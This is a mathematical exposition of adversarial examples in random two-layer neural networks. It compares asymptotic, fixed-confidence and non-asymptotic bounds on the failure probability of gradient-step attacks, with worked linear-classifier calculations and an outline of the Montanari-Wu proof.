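# Asymptotic and non-asymptotic guarantees for adversarial attacks on high-dimensional random networks

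## Random networks, small perturbations and the probability that an attack fails

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly and deliberately to change a classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first such examples for deep neural networks by running a numerical optimiser on an image until the label changed. Often a person cannot tell the altered image from the original. One line of mathematical work tries to explain adversarial examples by studying an unusually simple case, an untrained network with random weights. Several theorems show that, for such networks, a small and easily computed change to the input flips the output with probability tending to one as the number of input coordinates grows.

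A result of this form is an asymptotic guarantee. It does not specify how large the network must be for the attack to be reliable, or how often the attack fails at, say, 784 input coordinates, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image of a digit. A non-asymptotic guarantee bounds the failure probability at each finite size. Whether a proof yields such a bound depends on how it handles the attack and the randomness of the network, so both need exact definitions.

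### The gradient-step attack

The classifier considered here has two possible answers. It computes a real number f(x) from an input x, which is a list of d real numbers, and its answer is the sign of f(x). Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, call an attack successful if the altered input x′ gives the opposite sign and the perturbation size ε, the Euclidean length ‖x′ − x‖, is much smaller than ‖x‖. The definition does not refer to a correct answer, because an untrained network has none. Attacks on a trained image classifier normally start from an image that it classifies correctly, so a change of sign is an error.

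The gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives of f, points in the direction in which f rises fastest. A gradient-step attack moves the input along it once, downhill if f(x) is positive and uphill if f(x) is negative:

x′ = x − s · sign(f(x)) · ∇f(x)

Here s > 0 is the step size, and the perturbation size is ε = s‖∇f(x)‖. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist nearby in another direction, so the attack's failure probability is an upper bound on the probability that an input is safe.

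The idea goes back to the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry in the gradient of the training cost. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.25 per pixel gave a simple softmax classifier (a linear model) an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network, a type of deep network, an error rate of 89.4%. Their method limits the largest change to any one pixel, whereas the theorems on random networks mostly concern steps along the gradient itself, measured by Euclidean length. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a variant of that kind, due to Kurakin and colleagues, which divides the gradient by its Euclidean length.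 If the entries of the gradient look like independent Gaussian draws, the choice matters fairly little, because a sign step changes a linear function about 80% (√(2/π)) as much as a gradient step of equal Euclidean length.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the method on an explanation now usually called the linearity hypothesis. If f(x) = w·x and each coordinate of x moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of a given typical size, this sum grows in proportion to the dimension d, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that the resulting networks stay close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

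### The random two-layer network

The standard test case for this hypothesis is the function

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

The network has m hidden neurons, and m is called its width. Each neuron computes a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the d input coordinates and applies a fixed activation function σ to it. The output is the sum of the results with weights aᵢ. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the variance is 1/d for the entries of each wᵢ and 1/m for each aᵢ. The input has length √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude one. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) uses output weights of ±1/√m instead, which does not change any of the orders of magnitude below.

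If σ were linear, the whole network would be linear too. The most common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). Which theorems apply depends on whether σ is Lipschitz and whether it is smooth. An activation is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded, meaning |σ(t) − σ(u)| ≤ L|t − u| for some constant L. We call it smooth if σ′ satisfies the same kind of inequality. ReLU is Lipschitz with L = 1 but not smooth, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The softplus function log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth approximation to ReLU, has both properties, while t² is smooth but not Lipschitz.

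The variances 1/d and 1/m keep the inputs to the hidden neurons and the network's output at a fixed scale. For a fixed input x, wᵢ·x is a sum of d independent Gaussian terms with total variance ‖x‖²/d = 1, so the input to each hidden neuron is a standard Gaussian Z for any d. The output f(x) is a sum of m terms with independent random signs, each with variance E[σ(Z)²]/m, where E denotes the average. The variance of f(x) is therefore E[σ(Z)²], which does not depend on d or m. For ReLU this variance is 1/2, so f(x) typically has size about 0.7, and by symmetry it is positive half the time.

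We can estimate the gradient's length in the same way. The gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ. When we average its squared length, the cross terms cancel because the aᵢ have independent signs, leaving the average of σ′(Z)²‖w‖² for a single neuron. Since ‖w‖² is close to 1 in high dimension, this is about E[σ′(Z)²]. For ReLU that is again 1/2, so the gradient also has length about 0.7.

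The importance of the convention ‖x‖ = √d depends on the activation. With ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the scale is irrelevant. Montanari and Wu give an example where the scale matters. If σ(t) = max(0, t − 1) and the input's norm is much smaller than √d, then with high probability every wᵢ·x is far below 1, so all the neurons output zero and no small perturbation changes the output.

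### Why a perturbation of order one can flip the sign

If f were exactly linear near x, a step of length ε against the gradient would lower f by ε‖∇f(x)‖, and the sign would flip once ε exceeded |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Both |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ are of order one, so the required ε is too, while the input has length √d. A step of length 1 is 3.6% of the input's length at d = 784, and about 0.26% for a 224 by 224 colour image, where d = 150,528. Occasionally the Gaussian output f(x) is several times its typical size, and a step of fixed length is then too short to flip the sign even in the linear case.

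Random noise of the same length as the gradient step barely changes f. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it changes f by only about ‖∇f(x)‖/√d per unit of length, and noise would have to be about as long as the input to have a comparable effect. There is also little room to improve on the gradient step. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that even a random linear classifier with high probability keeps its sign until the input has moved a distance of order ‖x‖/√d.

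Real networks are not linear, so the argument requires the gradient to stay nearly constant along the step. Bubeck and colleagues show why it does. A perturbation of length r, chosen independently of the weights, shifts the input to each hidden neuron by about r/√d. At d = 784 and r = 1, this is a shift of 0.036 in a quantity of typical size 1, which hardly changes the slope of a smooth activation. The curvature of f is of order 1/d along a fixed direction and of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, along the worst direction. The gradient therefore changes only by a small fraction of itself as long as the perturbation is much shorter than √d. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable with √d, but the attack does not move the input that far.

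ReLU's slope jumps, so it needs a different calculation, which counts the neurons that switch on or off. A step of length 1 at right angles to an input of length 28 turns the input by about two degrees. A randomly drawn neuron switches with probability equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees, or 1.1%. With 1,000 hidden neurons, about eleven switch, and the other 989 or so still contribute to the gradient exactly as before.

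This count helps in judging an objection to the hypothesis. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many regions of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an input and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart share a region. In the trained networks they did not, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper presents these results as falsifying the linear explanation. They are decisive against a strict version, in which both points lie in one linear region, but much weaker against approximate linearity. Each of the eleven switches above is also a boundary crossing, yet the gradient barely turns, and a count of crossings doesn't measure how far it turns. The excess of crossings in the attack direction is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that this direction is special. The same concern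 arises for random networks, where the gradient depends on the weights that define f and so can't be treated as a direction chosen independently of f. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling all directions at once, while Montanari and Wu control only the gradient direction and have to handle the dependence explicitly.

Simulations agree with the scaling. For each pair of sizes d and m, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks, tried 100 inputs on each, and searched for the smallest step size below 20 that flipped the sign of the output. That step size and the length of the gradient both stayed roughly constant as d and m varied. With d and m above 50, all 10,000 attempts succeeded. This result is weaker than it looks as a measurement of the failure probability, because the search picked a separate step size for each input and allowed changes larger than the input. At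 d = 50 the input has length 7, and a step size near 20 times a gradient of order one would exceed that.

### What the probability refers to

A failure probability is defined only once we specify what is random. Depending on the theorem, this may be the weights, the test input or the training data.

Montanari and Wu fix the input and draw the weights at random, as does the main theorem of Daniely and Schacham (2020) in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, which started this line of work with networks whose layers shrink from one to the next. The Gaussian weight distribution is rotationally invariant, so in the two-layer network the attack fails with the same probability p for every input of length √d. Markov's inequality, which Daniely and Schacham also use, turns this into a statement about most inputs of a single network. Averaged over networks, the share of inputs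 that resist the attack is p, so at most a fraction √p of networks can have a share above √p. This bound is weaker than p itself. If p is 0.01, it guarantees that at most one network in ten resists the attack on more than one input in ten. The argument also requires the input distribution to be independent of the weights.

Other theorems treat only the test input as random. They use the geometry of the input distribution and hold for any classifier that gives neither of its two answers too rarely. Daniely and Schacham object that such results cover only tasks on which every classifier is vulnerable, whereas adversarial examples are puzzling because people do the same tasks without being fooled. Theorems with random weights apply even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

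When the weights are fitted to training data, they depend on the sample. An input from that sample is then not independent of the weights, so the calculation for a fixed input no longer applies. "The attack succeeds with probability 0.99" may thus mean that the attack on one given picture succeeds against 99 out of 100 random networks, that it succeeds on 99 out of 100 pictures against one given network, or that 99 out of 100 training samples produce a vulnerable network.

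All of these theorems use the phrases "converges in probability" and "with high probability". A random quantity converges in probability to a value if, for any fixed tolerance, the chance that it misses the value by more than the tolerance tends to zero. For example, the squared length of a weight vector wᵢ has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is 0.14 at d = 100 and 0.014 at d = 10,000, so it converges in probability to 1. The output f(x) stays random at every size, and only its distribution converges, to a Gaussian. An event happens "with high probability" if its probability tends to one as d grows. Usage is a little loose, though. The main theorem of Daniely and Mehalel, for instance, guarantees a success probability of at least 0.95 for large enough networks.

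### Why anyone studies untrained networks

Training usually starts from random weights at about the scale described above, which practitioners call Xavier initialization, so a theorem about random networks applies to networks at the start of training. Random networks are also one of the few settings that allow exact calculation. For a fixed input, the values that reach the hidden neurons are exactly independent standard Gaussians, and the component of each weight vector orthogonal to the input is independent of them. Training destroys both properties. Models that keep the hidden layer random and train only the output weights lie between random and fully trained networks.

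Random networks are also studied to help explain why adversarial examples exist. Daniely and Schacham conclude that one should expect adversarial examples unless something restricts the weights or the inputs, so robustness, rather than vulnerability, would need explaining. The argument is weak because it covers most random weights, and trained weights are not a typical Gaussian draw. A property that holds for nearly all draws can fail on the small set that training reaches. Their evidence on trained networks comes from a modest experiment. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They scaled the images to length 28 and searched for adversarial examples by taking repeated gradient steps from 1,000 images. For most of these images they found one within a few units, which is the distance that the theory of random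 weights predicts up to a constant.

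## What a probability tending to one leaves unsaid

Let p(d) be the failure probability of an attack on a random network with d input coordinates. The asymptotic guarantee that p(d) tends to zero means that for every tolerance η > 0 there exists a dimension D(η) such that p(d) ≤ η whenever d ≥ D(η). A proof must show that D(η) exists but need not find its value, and many proofs give no way to find it.

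The limit of the failure probability p(d) does not depend on its values at any finite set of dimensions. If p(d) were 1 for every d up to a billion and 1/d after that, the attack would still succeed with probability tending to one. The guarantee is therefore compatible with an attack that never works at d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a 32 by 32 colour image. Simulations by Bubeck and colleagues make that very unlikely for two-layer random networks, but the limit adds nothing to this experimental evidence at that size.

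Most of the theorems also involve the width m, and the failure probability is below η once m and d both exceed some number N(η). A network with 20 hidden neurons may never meet this condition, however large its input. Montanari and Wu prove in their general two-layer theorem that, for any sequence ξ_d that increases to infinity, however slowly, there exist step sizes s_d ≤ ξ_d for which the failure probability tends to zero and the perturbation becomes negligible compared with the input. This result does not determine how often an attack at d = 3,072 will fail or which step size to use. The same theorem does, however, include an inequality for the perturbation size that holds at every m and d, up to a constant that depends on the activation.

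### Four ways of tending to zero

The following four functions of d all tend to zero, so an asymptotic guarantee cannot distinguish between them.

| Failure probability p(d) | At d = 3,072 | At d = 150,528 | Dimension at which p(d) reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ln d | 12.5% | 8.4% | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| d^(−1/4) | 13.4% | 5.1% | 10⁸ |
| d^(−1/2) | 1.8% | 0.26% | 10⁴ |
| exp(−√d) | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 22 |

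An attack with failure probability 1/ln d, where d is the number of input coordinates, would satisfy the theorem because its success probability tends to one. It would still fail about one time in nine on a 58 by 58 colour image (d ≈ 10⁴), one in twelve on a 224 by 224 colour image, and one in eighteen on a 33-megapixel colour image (d ≈ 10⁸). Reducing the failure rate to about one in a hundred would take 10⁴³ coordinates, which no input will ever have.

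The order of the rows can also mislead at realistic sizes. The function 1/ln d eventually decreases the slowest of the four, but it is smaller than d^(−1/4) at every dimension from about 5 to about 5,500, including 3,072. A convergence rate without its constant doesn't give a numerical bound for any particular network. A failure probability "of order 1/√d" might be bounded by 100/√d, which is vacuous up to d = 10,000 and reaches 1% only at d = 10⁸.

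### Three grades of guarantee

We can't conclude anything about a network with d = 3,072 and m = 1,000 from an asymptotic guarantee. The guarantee does imply that the attack's failure probability can't level off at 10% as networks grow. This is enough to refute the idea that high dimension by itself eventually protects random networks.

We can apply a fixed-confidence guarantee, such as the success probability of at least 0.95 in the main theorem of Daniely and Mehalel, to our network only if we know the numerical size thresholds and the network exceeds them. The attack then fails for at most 5% of weight draws, and this bound is the same for a network ten times as large. Without numerical thresholds, a fixed-confidence guarantee is weaker than an asymptotic one for the same perturbations, because setting η = 0.05 in the definition of the limit already gives the 0.95 guarantee.

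We can evaluate a non-asymptotic bound at a specific dimension d. If the bound were 30/√d, the failure probability at d = 3,072 would be at most 54%, which is an informative but weak guarantee. This probability is over draws of the weights, so we still need Markov's inequality to make a statement about the inputs of one particular network.

Some theorems fall between these grades. For activations that are both Lipschitz and smooth, Bubeck and colleagues show that a single gradient step of suitable size fails with probability at most γ if m ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(m/γ) log(1/γ). This bound is non-asymptotic in form, since it holds for finite m and d, but C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants that depend on the activation. They remark that their proof easily gives explicit values. Until someone computes those values, the theorem can't be used to check whether d = 3,072 is large enough for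 γ = 0.05.

### The central limit theorem and its rate

The central limit theorem is the standard example of a limit that acquired a rate later. Take n independent draws from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, add them up and divide by √n. As n grows, the probability that the result is at most t tends to Φ(t), the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The theorem needs only a finite variance, and under that assumption alone the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942 independently added one assumption, that the average ρ of the absolute cube of a draw is finite. They obtained an inequality for every n and every t:

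|P(normalised sum ≤ t) − Φ(t)| ≤ Cρ/√n

Esseen's original value for C was 7.59, and later work has brought it below 0.4748. For coin flips worth +1 or −1, ρ is 1. With 1,000 flips, the old constant bounds the error by 24 percentage points and the new one by 1.5. The true error is about 1.3 points, half the probability of an exact tie, so the modern bound is nearly tight and no general rate better than 1/√n is possible. Both bounds shrink at this rate, but guaranteeing an error of 1 percentage point requires 576,000 flips with the old constant and about 2,300 with the new one.

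The output of a random two-layer network is a sum of this kind, with m independent terms aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). For ReLU and Gaussian output weights, rescaling the terms to variance 1 gives ρ ≈ 3.6. The distribution function of f(x) is therefore within 1.71/√m of a Gaussian one, or 5.4 percentage points at m = 1,000 and one point at m ≈ 29,000. Montanari and Wu say their proof gives no rate for the success probability because it relies on a uniform central limit theorem that has none. They recover a rate by assuming a Lipschitz activation, just as Berry and Esseen needed an extra assumption to get theirs.

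### Why many limit proofs give no rate

Weak convergence is one of three common tools of probability theory that produce limits without rates. Random quantities Xₙ converge weakly to X if the average of h(Xₙ) tends to the average of h(X) for each bounded continuous function h. The speed may differ for each h. An attack either fails or succeeds, so the function that marks failure jumps between 0 and 1, and a proof has to bound it above and below by continuous functions. Tighter bounds need steeper functions, for which convergence may be slower, and the definition does not limit how much slower.

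The dominated convergence theorem also gives no rate of convergence. If functions hₙ(u) tend to zero at each point u and all stay below one fixed integrable function, their integrals tend to zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, let hₙ(u) equal 1 for u < rₙ and 0 elsewhere, where rₙ is any sequence tending to zero. At each u > 0 the functions are eventually zero, so the theorem applies, and the integral is exactly rₙ. All four functions in the table above can serve as rₙ.

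Compactness arguments work by contradiction. Suppose p(d) exceeds 1% for infinitely many d. By compactness, we can choose a sequence of these dimensions along which the random objects converge, and we then show that their limit would have impossible properties. So p(d) exceeds 1% for only finitely many d, but the argument gives no bound on the largest of them.

Stewart (2017), in *Total variation approximation of random orthogonal matrices by Gaussian matrices*, compares a suitably rescaled rectangular block of a random orthogonal matrix with a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. She writes the distance between the two distributions as the average of |R − 1|, where R is the ratio of their probability densities, and shows that R converges to 1 in probability if the block has far fewer entries than the full matrix has rows. Since R is never negative and has mean 1, the average of |R − 1|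 must then tend to zero. This last step gives no rate, so the proof does not show whether the convergence is fast or slow.

### The linear classifier, worked exactly

For the linear classifier f(x) = w·x we can calculate the failure probability itself and compare it with limits and bounds. The gradient is w at every point, so the sign flips once ε exceeds |w·x|/‖w‖, which is also the distance from x to the hyperplane where f = 0. With ‖x‖ = √d this distance is √d·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and x. A gradient step of size ε therefore fails exactly when

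√d·|cos θ| ≥ ε

and no other attack of that size can then succeed (the case of equality has probability zero).

In the theorems on random networks, x is fixed and w is Gaussian. The direction of w is then uniformly random, so V = √d·cos θ has the same distribution as one coordinate of a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √d. The distribution would be the same if w were fixed and x were uniformly random. The density of V at v is proportional to (1 − v²/d)^((d−3)/2), which tends to the Gaussian shape exp(−v²/2) as d grows. Equivalently, cos²θ has a beta distribution, which is a special case of a result Frankl and Maehara prove in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution* for the angle between a line and a random subspace.

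A bound for every d follows from the moments of V. The average of V²ᵏ is the corresponding Gaussian moment, 1·3·5···(2k−1), multiplied by dᵏ/(d(d+2)···(d+2k−2)), and this fraction is at most 1. The odd moments are zero by symmetry. Summing the exponential series, we find that the average of exp(λV) is at most exp(λ²/2) for every λ. Markov's inequality then gives P(V ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε + λ²/2), which is smallest at λ = ε. Counting both signs of V, we get

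P(attack fails) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²/2)

The inequality contains no unspecified constant, and d does not appear in it at all.

| Failure probability | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, d = 10 | 34.3% | 3.7% | 0.001% |
| Exact, d = 100 | 32.0% | 4.5% | 0.23% |
| Limit 2(1 − Φ(ε)) | 31.7% | 4.6% | 0.27% |
| Bound 2 exp(−ε²/2) | 121% | 27% | 2.2% |

At d = 3,072 the exact values agree with the limit to within 0.01 percentage points. The simple bound is vacuous at ε = 1 and about eight times too large at ε = 3, so the limit is far more accurate here. We know this only because we can calculate the exact values, or because someone has bounded the error of the limit.

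Borel showed in 1906 that V is asymptotically Gaussian. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019) recall a short modern proof in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*. They write V as Z₁/√Q, where Z₁, …, Z_d are independent standard Gaussians and Q is the average of their squares. By the law of large numbers, Q tends to 1 in probability, so V behaves like Z₁. This form of the law gives no rate of convergence, but we can get one for Q from Chebyshev's inequality. Since the variance of Q is 2/d, Q differs from 1 by more than 0.1 with probability at most 200/d, or 6.5% at d = 3,072. Laurent and Massart's sharper inequality lowers this bound to 0.14%.

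Samani (2025), in *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector*, uses that sharper inequality to treat all d coordinates of the random point at once. For the linear classifier these are the entries of the gradient, up to a common factor. The limit statement is that the share of coordinates below any value t approaches Φ(t). Samani shows that the largest gap between the two exceeds a + b/2, for a > 0 and 0 ≤ b < 1, with probability at most

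2 exp(−2da²) + exp(−9db²/64) + exp(−db²)

For a gap of 0.1, split as a = 0.04 and b = 0.12, the bound is 2.5 at d = 100, 0.37 at d = 784 and 0.002 at d = 3,072. Even with an exponential rate and explicit constants, a bound can be vacuous at d = 100 and still be useful at d = 3,072.

Diaconis and Freedman (1987) proved the classical error bound for one or a few coordinates in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*. As Stewart states it, the total variation distance between the first k coordinates and k independent Gaussians is at most 2(k+3)/(d−k−3), for k up to d − 4. She defines this distance as twice the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event; Dümbgen and colleagues omit the factor of two from both the distance and the bound. With k = 1, the failure probability of the attack differs from 2(1 − Φ(ε)) by at most 4/(d −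 4), which is 4.2 percentage points at d = 100, 0.5 at d = 784 and 0.13 at d = 3,072.

Expanding the density of V in powers of 1/d shows that the bound has the correct order, 1/d, but its constant is too large, since the actual difference at ε = 1 is about 0.24/d. Later bounds are tighter. *Constructing exchangeable pairs by diffusion on manifolds and its application* (2020) derives a bound of roughly 2.8/d by following a random motion on the sphere, and Dümbgen and colleagues obtain 3/(2d − 3), or roughly 1.5/d.

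An additive error is of little use for rare failures, however. At ε = 5 the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and an uncertainty of 0.13 percentage points is some two thousand times larger. Dümbgen and colleagues solve this problem by bounding the ratio of the two densities instead of the difference in probability. For the linear classifier with d > 3, their result implies

P(attack fails) ≤ 2(1 − Φ(ε)) / √(1 − 3/d)

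At d = 3,072 the correction factor is 1.0005 for every ε, no matter how small the probability is. This non-asymptotic bound holds at every size, contains only known constants and stays accurate far into the tail.

### Perturbation size against failure probability

For fixed ε, the probability that the attack on a linear classifier fails tends to 2(1 − Φ(ε)) as the dimension d grows. This limit is positive, so increasing d alone does not make the attack reliable. The attack succeeds with probability tending to one only if ε grows with d, and the growth of ε determines the convergence rate.

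| Perturbation size ε | Bound on the failure probability | ε at d = 3,072 | As a share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln ln d) | 2/ln d | 2.0 | 3.7% |
| √(½ ln d) | 2d^(−1/4) | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| √(ln d) | 2d^(−1/2) | 2.8 | 5.1% |
| √2·d^(1/4) | 2 exp(−√d) | 10.5 | 19% |

These are the four rates compared earlier, up to a factor of two, but here they are all for the same classifier. In each row ε/√d tends to zero, so each perturbation is small by the usual definition. So it makes little sense to compare the rates in two theorems without also comparing the perturbation sizes they allow.

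A small increase in perturbation size makes the attack much more reliable. For a linear classifier, the attacker needs ε = √(2 ln(2/γ)) to bring the bound on the failure probability down to γ, which is 3.3 for one failure in a hundred and 5.4 for one in a million. For random two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues obtain a perturbation size of at most C₄√(log(1/γ)), the same dependence on γ as in the linear case. When γ is fixed, this limit is also fixed, and the result is a fixed-confidence guarantee. A success probability that stops at 0.95 therefore does not indicate a weak proof when the perturbation has constant length, because even for a linear classifier the probability cannot exceed some constant below one.

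The same calculation shows that no single rate can hold for all the step sizes allowed by Montanari and Wu's theorem, because they may grow arbitrarily slowly. This is true even with a central limit theorem that has an explicit error. Their assumptions allow σ(t) = t, which makes the network a linear classifier with a gradient of length close to 1. If the step size grows like √(2 ln ln ln d), the failure probability tends to zero, but it is still about 23% at d = 3,072 and 6.6% at d = 10¹⁰⁰.

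## How a proof for networks of any width loses the rate

Bubeck and colleagues needed the width m to grow more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d, and for ReLU no faster than exp(d^0.24). They left open whether wider networks are vulnerable too. Montanari and Wu (*Mathematical Statistics and Learning*, 2023) showed that two-layer networks are vulnerable as m and d both tend to infinity, however fast either grows relative to the other. The question matters because extremely wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a large literature uses them as models of real networks. If the old restriction had been necessary, exponentially wide networks might have been more robust than moderately wide ones that generalise about equally well.

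### One theorem, two kinds of guarantee

The theorem concerns a fixed input x of length √d. The activation σ must be continuous and not constant. It must have a derivative σ′ almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of total length zero, and σ′ must itself be continuous almost everywhere. Its growth must be at most polynomial:

|σ′(t)| ≤ C_σ(1 + |t|^(k−1))

for some constant C_σ and some positive integer k. ReLU and softplus satisfy this with k = 1 and t² with k = 2, while eᵗ grows too fast.

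Taken literally, these conditions allow a few functions for which the theorem is false. The Cantor function, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A network with this activation has zero gradient with probability one, so the attack never moves the input. In their abstract, Montanari and Wu restrict the result to locally Lipschitz activations, which have bounded slope on every finite interval. This restriction excludes such functions.

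The first half of the theorem bounds the perturbation size ε. For step size s and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ C s (1 + ln(1/δ)/√d)(1 + 1/√(mδ))

where C depends only on σ. At d = 3,072, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the two brackets multiply to 1.43, so in 99% of weight draws the perturbation is no longer than 1.43·C·s. The term with d comes from an average of d squared Gaussians, which Bernstein's inequality controls well. The term with m comes from averages over neurons. With a polynomially growing σ′ these can have heavy tails, and the proof uses the cruder Chebyshev inequality. Montanari and Wu do not compute C, but every step leading to it is explicit.

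This inequality can't prove that the attack works, because a step of length zero also satisfies it. The second half of the theorem gives only the limit already described. For any cap ξ_d that increases to infinity, there are step sizes s_d ≤ ξ_d for which the attack succeeds with probability tending to one while ε/√d tends to zero in probability.

### Gaussian conditioning

Let gᵢ = wᵢ·x be the input to hidden neuron i. The gradient is

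∇f(x) = a₁σ′(g₁)w₁ + … + aₘσ′(gₘ)wₘ

Each coefficient aᵢσ′(gᵢ) depends on the weight vector wᵢ through gᵢ. If the coefficients were independent of the weight vectors, the gradient would be a Gaussian vector once we fixed the coefficients. The attack adds a second dependence by sending the altered input back through the same weights.

The coefficients depend on the md hidden weights only through the m numbers gᵢ. Montanari and Wu therefore split each weight vector into a part along x and a remainder rᵢ perpendicular to it:

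wᵢ = (gᵢ/d)x + rᵢ

Perpendicular components of a Gaussian vector with equal variances are independent, so rᵢ is independent of gᵢ. We can now fix all the gᵢ and aᵢ, and with them the slopes, the output f(x) and its sign τ. The remainders are still fresh Gaussian vectors in the other d − 1 dimensions. In terms of the two parts, the gradient is

∇f(x) = αx + Σ aᵢσ′(gᵢ)rᵢ, with α = (1/d) Σ gᵢaᵢσ′(gᵢ)

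Because α is of order 1/d, the part of the gradient along x has length only of order 1/√d. The rest of the gradient is exactly Gaussian given the fixed quantities.

After the attack, neuron i receives wᵢ·x′ = gᵢ − τs wᵢ·∇f(x). The weight vector wᵢ overlaps with the gradient for several reasons. The gradient has a small component along x. It also contains the neuron's own term aᵢσ′(gᵢ)wᵢ, and wᵢ has length close to 1. Finally, wᵢ has small accidental overlaps with the weight vectors of all the other neurons, which add up to something like noise. Conditioning a second time, now on the part of the gradient perpendicular to x, turns this description into an exact formula:

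wᵢ·x′ = (1 − μ)gᵢ − β√m aᵢσ′(gᵢ) − γuᵢ

The uᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, independent of all the gᵢ and aᵢ. To achieve this, Montanari and Wu add an independent Gaussian term to the noise and subtract it again inside β. The coefficients μ, β and γ are random but the same for every neuron. (This γ has nothing to do with the tolerated failure probability in the bound of Bubeck and colleagues.)

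Consider a ReLU network with d = 784 and m = 1,000, attacked with ε = 2, which corresponds to a step size of about 2.83. The typical magnitudes are:

| Coefficient | Approximate value | In the example | Change it causes in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | τsα | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| β | τs/√m | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| γ | ε/√d | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The coefficients β and γ shift a typical neuron's input by similar amounts, but β changes the output almost thirty times as much. To first order, shifting neuron i's input changes the output by aᵢσ′(gᵢ) times the shift. The β shift is proportional to aᵢσ′(gᵢ), so each neuron's contribution is proportional to (aᵢσ′(gᵢ))², and all the contributions have the same sign. They sum to about s·E[σ′(g)²], where g is a standard Gaussian. The noise uᵢ is independent of aᵢ, so its contributions mostly cancel.

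A supporting lemma shows that μ, β and γ all tend to zero in probability if the step size approaches a fixed positive value. The large dimension makes μ and γ small, and the large width makes β small. The proof does not involve comparing m with d, so it needs no upper limit on the width.

### Why the ordinary central limit theorem fails

It remains to show that the first-order calculation is accurate. Let bᵢ = √m aᵢ, so that the bᵢ are standard Gaussians, and let θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) stand for possible values of (μ, β, γ). Define

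h_θ(b, g, u) = bσ((1 − θ₁)g − θ₂bσ′(g) − θ₃u) − bσ(g)

The change in the output, f(x′) − f(x), is then 1/√m times the sum of h_θ(bᵢ, gᵢ, uᵢ) over all neurons, evaluated at θ = (μ, β, γ). (Montanari and Wu label this sum as the new output rather than the change, a slip that does not affect the proof.)

For a fixed θ, the m terms are independent and identically distributed, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies. Chebyshev's inequality would also give an explicit bound. In the ReLU example, with θ fixed at its typical value, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with an intended change of about 1.4.

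But μ and β depend on the same aᵢ and gᵢ that appear in the sum, and a statement that holds for each fixed θ can fail for a θ that depends on the sample. For example, if we fix a finite set of values and then draw m random points between 0 and 1, the probability that any point equals one of the values is zero. If we instead choose the values after seeing the points, all m points can match.

Montanari and Wu get round this by controlling all values of θ in a cube at once. Let Gₘ(θ) be the sum divided by √m, minus its mean. Stein's lemma, which states that E[bφ(b)] = E[φ′(b)] for a standard Gaussian b, gives the mean and leads to an exact identity:

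f(x′) − f(x) = Gₘ(μ, β, γ) − β√m·Q(μ, β, γ)

where

Q(θ) = E[σ′(g)σ′((1 − θ₁)g − θ₂bσ′(g) − θ₃u)]

and the average is over independent standard Gaussians b, g and u. The last term is the intended change. The attack works as planned if the fluctuation Gₘ is small at the random point (μ, β, γ).

Their Lemma 3.4 is a uniform central limit theorem. As m grows, the whole random function Gₘ on the cube −1 ≤ θⱼ ≤ 1 converges weakly to a continuous Gaussian process G. As *Donsker theorems for diffusions* recalls, such a theorem combines two limit statements: the values at any finite list of points converge jointly, and the random functions are asymptotically tight. On the cube, tightness means roughly that for large m the function is unlikely to vary much between nearby points.

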